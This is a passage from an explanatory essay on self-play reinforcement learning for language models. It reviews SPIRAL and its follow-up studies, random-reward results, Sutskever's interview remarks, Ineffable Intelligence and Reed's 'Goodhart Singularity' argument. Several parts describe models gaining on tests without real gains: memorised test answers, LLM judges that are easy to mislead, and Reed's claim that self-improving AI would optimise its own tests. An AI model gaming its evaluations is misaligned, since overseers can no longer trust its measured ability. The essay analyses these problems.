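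XLand is much better evidence of transfer than hide-and-seek, but competition explains only part of that transfer. Many of the games involved cooperation, and the changing mix of tasks was particularly important. Earning some reward is also easier than playing well, and Stooke and colleagues describe the agent's behaviour as generally applicable rather than optimal for any one task. All the held-out games used the same physics, controls and kinds of object, so the agent was general only within XLand.

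### SPIRAL and its controls

A language model has already learned a great deal before self-play begins, so a narrow game might be enough to improve its reasoning. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. Each model played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before every move. Each side received a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

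Because the two seats in a game can have unequal chances, the training used

advantage = result − b

where b is a running average of results for that seat in that game. If the first player at tic-tac-toe averages +0.4, a win from that seat counts as +0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, models stopped writing out their reasoning and their maths scores fell from 35% to 12%.

The researchers then tested the models on six sets of maths problems and two sets of science and general-knowledge questions. The table shows average scores, including those of models trained instead to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

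| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play | Gain from self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 | 1.4 |

Repeating the Qwen3-4B-Base experiment with three random seeds gave 44.5 ± 0.5 for self-play and 39.6 ± 0.4 for imitation, so variation between seeds does not explain the difference. Doubling the number of games used for imitation did not help.

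The choice of opponent mattered too. When Qwen3-4B-Base trained on poker alone, it scored 43.4 after playing itself, 33.4 after playing a fixed Gemini model and 29.6 after playing a fixed Mistral model. The last two scores were below its starting score, even though its win rate against Gemini rose from zero to 62.5% during training. The higher win rate clearly did not reflect broader improvement, and the lower scores make it unlikely that practising the game or the answer format alone produced SPIRAL's gains.

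To explain the transfer, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 look for patterns in the models' reasoning. Late in training, the models worked through cases one by one in 72% of the poker games and 71% of the maths solutions. They explicitly calculated expected value in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These figures show that the models used some of the same methods in both, but not that they learned those methods from poker, since working through cases is a common way to solve maths problems.

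### Later tests of SPIRAL

Other groups have found smaller gains. In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran SPIRAL's official code on Qwen3-4B-Base. The model's average score on the same eight tests rose from 33.1 to 37.5, a gain of 4.4 points, compared with 10.5 in the original study. One maths test accounts for half of the 4.4-point gain, and the score on another fell. The comparison isn't exact, because the original study averaged 32 attempts at the small competition tests, and Feng and colleagues were using SPIRAL as the baseline for their own method.

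Feng and colleagues based their method on a criticism of SPIRAL. A model can win at poker with the rule "King beats Queen" or by enumerating the cases and computing expected values. Only the second approach helps with mathematics, yet the game rewards both equally. They therefore had GPT-4 score how abstract the reasoning was and whether it developed from turn to turn, and gave more weight to games that scored well. The average reached 43.3. If the improvement holds up, it came from adding GPT-4's opinion of the reasoning to the reward for the result of the game.

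*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested SPIRAL on a version of Qwen3-4B that had already learned to reason. Its average score on seven tests rose from 60.7 to 63.8, but two of the tests account for the whole gain, and its score on hard science questions fell slightly. A model trained only on a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, gained 1.3 points, so some of the benefit may not require competition.

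*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative follow-up because it separates self-play from imitation. A language model wrote 26 new two-player games by filling in templates whose scoring code it could not alter. A second model independently implemented each game from the same description, and the researchers discarded any game whose two versions produced different results. Adding SPIRAL's three games brought the total to 29 families of games.

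Each model first imitated a larger model's play and then trained by self-play. The table shows averages over 13 tests.

| Model | Before | SPIRAL's games: imitation | SPIRAL's games: then self-play | 29 families: imitation | 29 families: then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 68.4 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 42.7 | 42.9 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
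| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Self-play on SPIRAL's games added 0.2 to 1.9 points. On the larger collection, it added 0.3 to 2.8 points with a new method of estimating b that pools information across similar games. With SPIRAL's own method, two of the four models got slightly worse.

Imitation raised the score far more, even when the text wasn't about games. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 60.8 by imitating the same larger model's solutions to ordinary reasoning problems. With the amount of text held constant, raising the number of game families from 4 to 23 also increased the score after imitation, from 59.1 to 63.5.

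Imitation may already have produced gains that self-play would otherwise have made, so these results don't contradict SPIRAL's. They do suggest that self-play adds little once a model has learned to reason well by other means.

### Could the gains come from the base model?

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic rewards, describes 2025 experiments in which Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen model specialised in maths with randomly assigned rewards. The model's accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains mostly disappeared on a newer competition.

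Researchers disagree about how a random reward can help. One explanation is that a common safeguard, which limits how far each update can move the model, strengthens habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that under random rewards this kind of training mainly changes how varied the model's choices are. Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also links the gains to memorised answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes more generally that random rewards can make an ability easier to use if the starting model can already show it when prompted.

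SPIRAL's results partly fit this picture. Its largest gains were on base Qwen models, while models already trained to follow instructions or to reason gained only 1 to 3 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning on maths problems brought Qwen3-4B-Base to 46.0, and doing SPIRAL first raised that only to 46.5, which suggests that the two kinds of training bring out much the same ability. However, doing SPIRAL after the maths training raised the score to 48.1.

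But random reinforcement can't easily explain all of these results. Octothinker, which is not a Qwen model, gained 8 points. Training against an opponent that moved at random caused a collapse, and training against fixed opponents brought no overall gain. A more direct test would keep the self-play games the same but choose each winner by coin toss. Without that test, the most likely explanation is that self-play mostly makes a model better at using reasoning it already had, perhaps with a small gain beyond that.

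That would still be useful, since it requires no human answers, but the starting model would largely determine how far performance could improve. Liu and colleagues reported that SPIRAL's gains began to level off in longer runs. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) found a similar plateau in another form of language-model self-play, where scores stopped rising after three of six rounds. That method teaches a model to resemble a set of good answers, so a limit is less surprising there than in a game.

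### "Too narrow"

By November 2025 Sutskever was much less optimistic. In an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, he said self-play had appealed to him because it could create models from computing power alone, without data. But he now considered the form researchers had used, in which agents compete against one another, "too narrow". He thought it was good for negotiation, conflict, strategy and some social skills.

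He also said that self-play had come into use in a different form, such as debate between two systems or a prover-verifier setup, in which one model produces a solution and another looks for mistakes in it. A model that judges answers can likewise earn rewards for catching errors. These methods no longer need a game that demands general skills, because the problem can come from any field and the competition serves to check the work. Their success depends on whether the verifier can recognise a mistake, and language-model judges are easy to mislead.

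Sutskever also saw competition as useful because it gives agents a reason to differ. If several agents can see one another's work on a problem, an agent may do better by trying an approach the others haven't taken. That could help with the lack of variety that weakens ordinary self-play.

He offered no experiments to support the charge of narrowness. SPIRAL's gains in maths are some evidence against it, but the hide-and-seek results and the small gains on well-trained models are evidence for it.

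### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, left Google DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. In this method, which AlphaGo and AlphaZero also used, a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever in Europe.

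By September, six people had joined the company as "cofounders", including Wojciech Czarnecki, who worked on AlphaStar, XLand and the spinning-top hypothesis, and Junhyuk Oh, who led reinforcement learning for AlphaStar. The company confirmed the hires.

Silver and Sutskever may disagree less than it appears. Reinforcement learning doesn't require an opponent, since a system can also learn by trial and error from a laboratory experiment or a computer program. Ineffable could therefore be committed to reinforcement learning without relying much on self-play. Money and staff are not evidence that the approach leads to general ability, and AlphaZero's record supports it only in games with complete rules. An agent that did well on tasks unlike any in its training would be convincing evidence, but this is a harder test than XLand's.

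### The Goodhart singularity

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) disputes the widespread expectation that once AI can do AI research, each generation will build a better one and superintelligence in every field will soon follow. Reed argues that any system improving itself in isolation would instead get better at its own tests while its ability in the outside world lagged behind.

The argument starts from the claim that AI systems get good at what they can practise. For most work, the available text describes the task but doesn't record anyone doing it. Reed compares training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Learning more efficiently from data won't help if the relevant data doesn't exist.

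Reed has two objections to simulated practice, the obvious alternative. The first is that a system can't tell whether it is improving at a task without some access to real success. Even in programming, where checking is comparatively easy, software maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on one popular test. The second objection, which Reed calls more speculative, is that some information doesn't exist until people act. For example, no simulation can reveal what customers will buy if they haven't decided yet. Reed concludes that superintelligence in most fields will have to wait until AI is used throughout the economy.

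AlphaZero is a counterexample to the broadest version of this claim, but only because the rules of its games completely define winning. Reed makes a similar exception for programming, where the text is the task. The argument is strongest for work such as running a company, where nobody can write down rules that completely define success.

The best reply is that an AI wouldn't need to practise everything in advance if it could learn very quickly once it reached the real world. Reed answers that researchers would need a varied set of real problems to tell which learning method was best. XLand provides some evidence for the reply, since practice on many simulated games let an agent learn new ones in about half an hour. But the new games were in the same simulator, so the result doesn't show whether an agent could learn as quickly in the real world.

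A commenter on Reed's essay also argued that ability may not grow in step with practice, because networks sometimes begin to generalise suddenly after long training. The commenter added that companies could collect real data from a few industries where AI is easy to introduce, without waiting for the whole economy. In making this second point, the commenter accepts that outside information is necessary and disputes only how hard it is to get. Reed partly anticipates this objection by suggesting that AI companies may take over one industry at a time, or recreate parts of the economy themselves.

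### The role of competition in leading models

As far as Reed can tell, building special environments for reinforcement learning is a major source of progress in the strongest general models. According to Mechanize, a company that supplies these environments, an engineer notices a particular failure in a leading model and spends about a week building an environment with tasks to correct it. People choose what the model practises, and the model does not need an opponent.

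Sutskever's account to Patel is compatible with this. He said that different companies' models are alike because they all begin by learning from nearly the same data, and that they start to differ only in later training, including reinforcement learning. He believed developers were using judges rewarded for finding mistakes, which would give competition a supporting role.

Neither account comes from inside a leading laboratory's current training programme. They suggest that AlphaZero-style self-play is not the main source of these models' general ability, but some developers may use it more than outsiders know.
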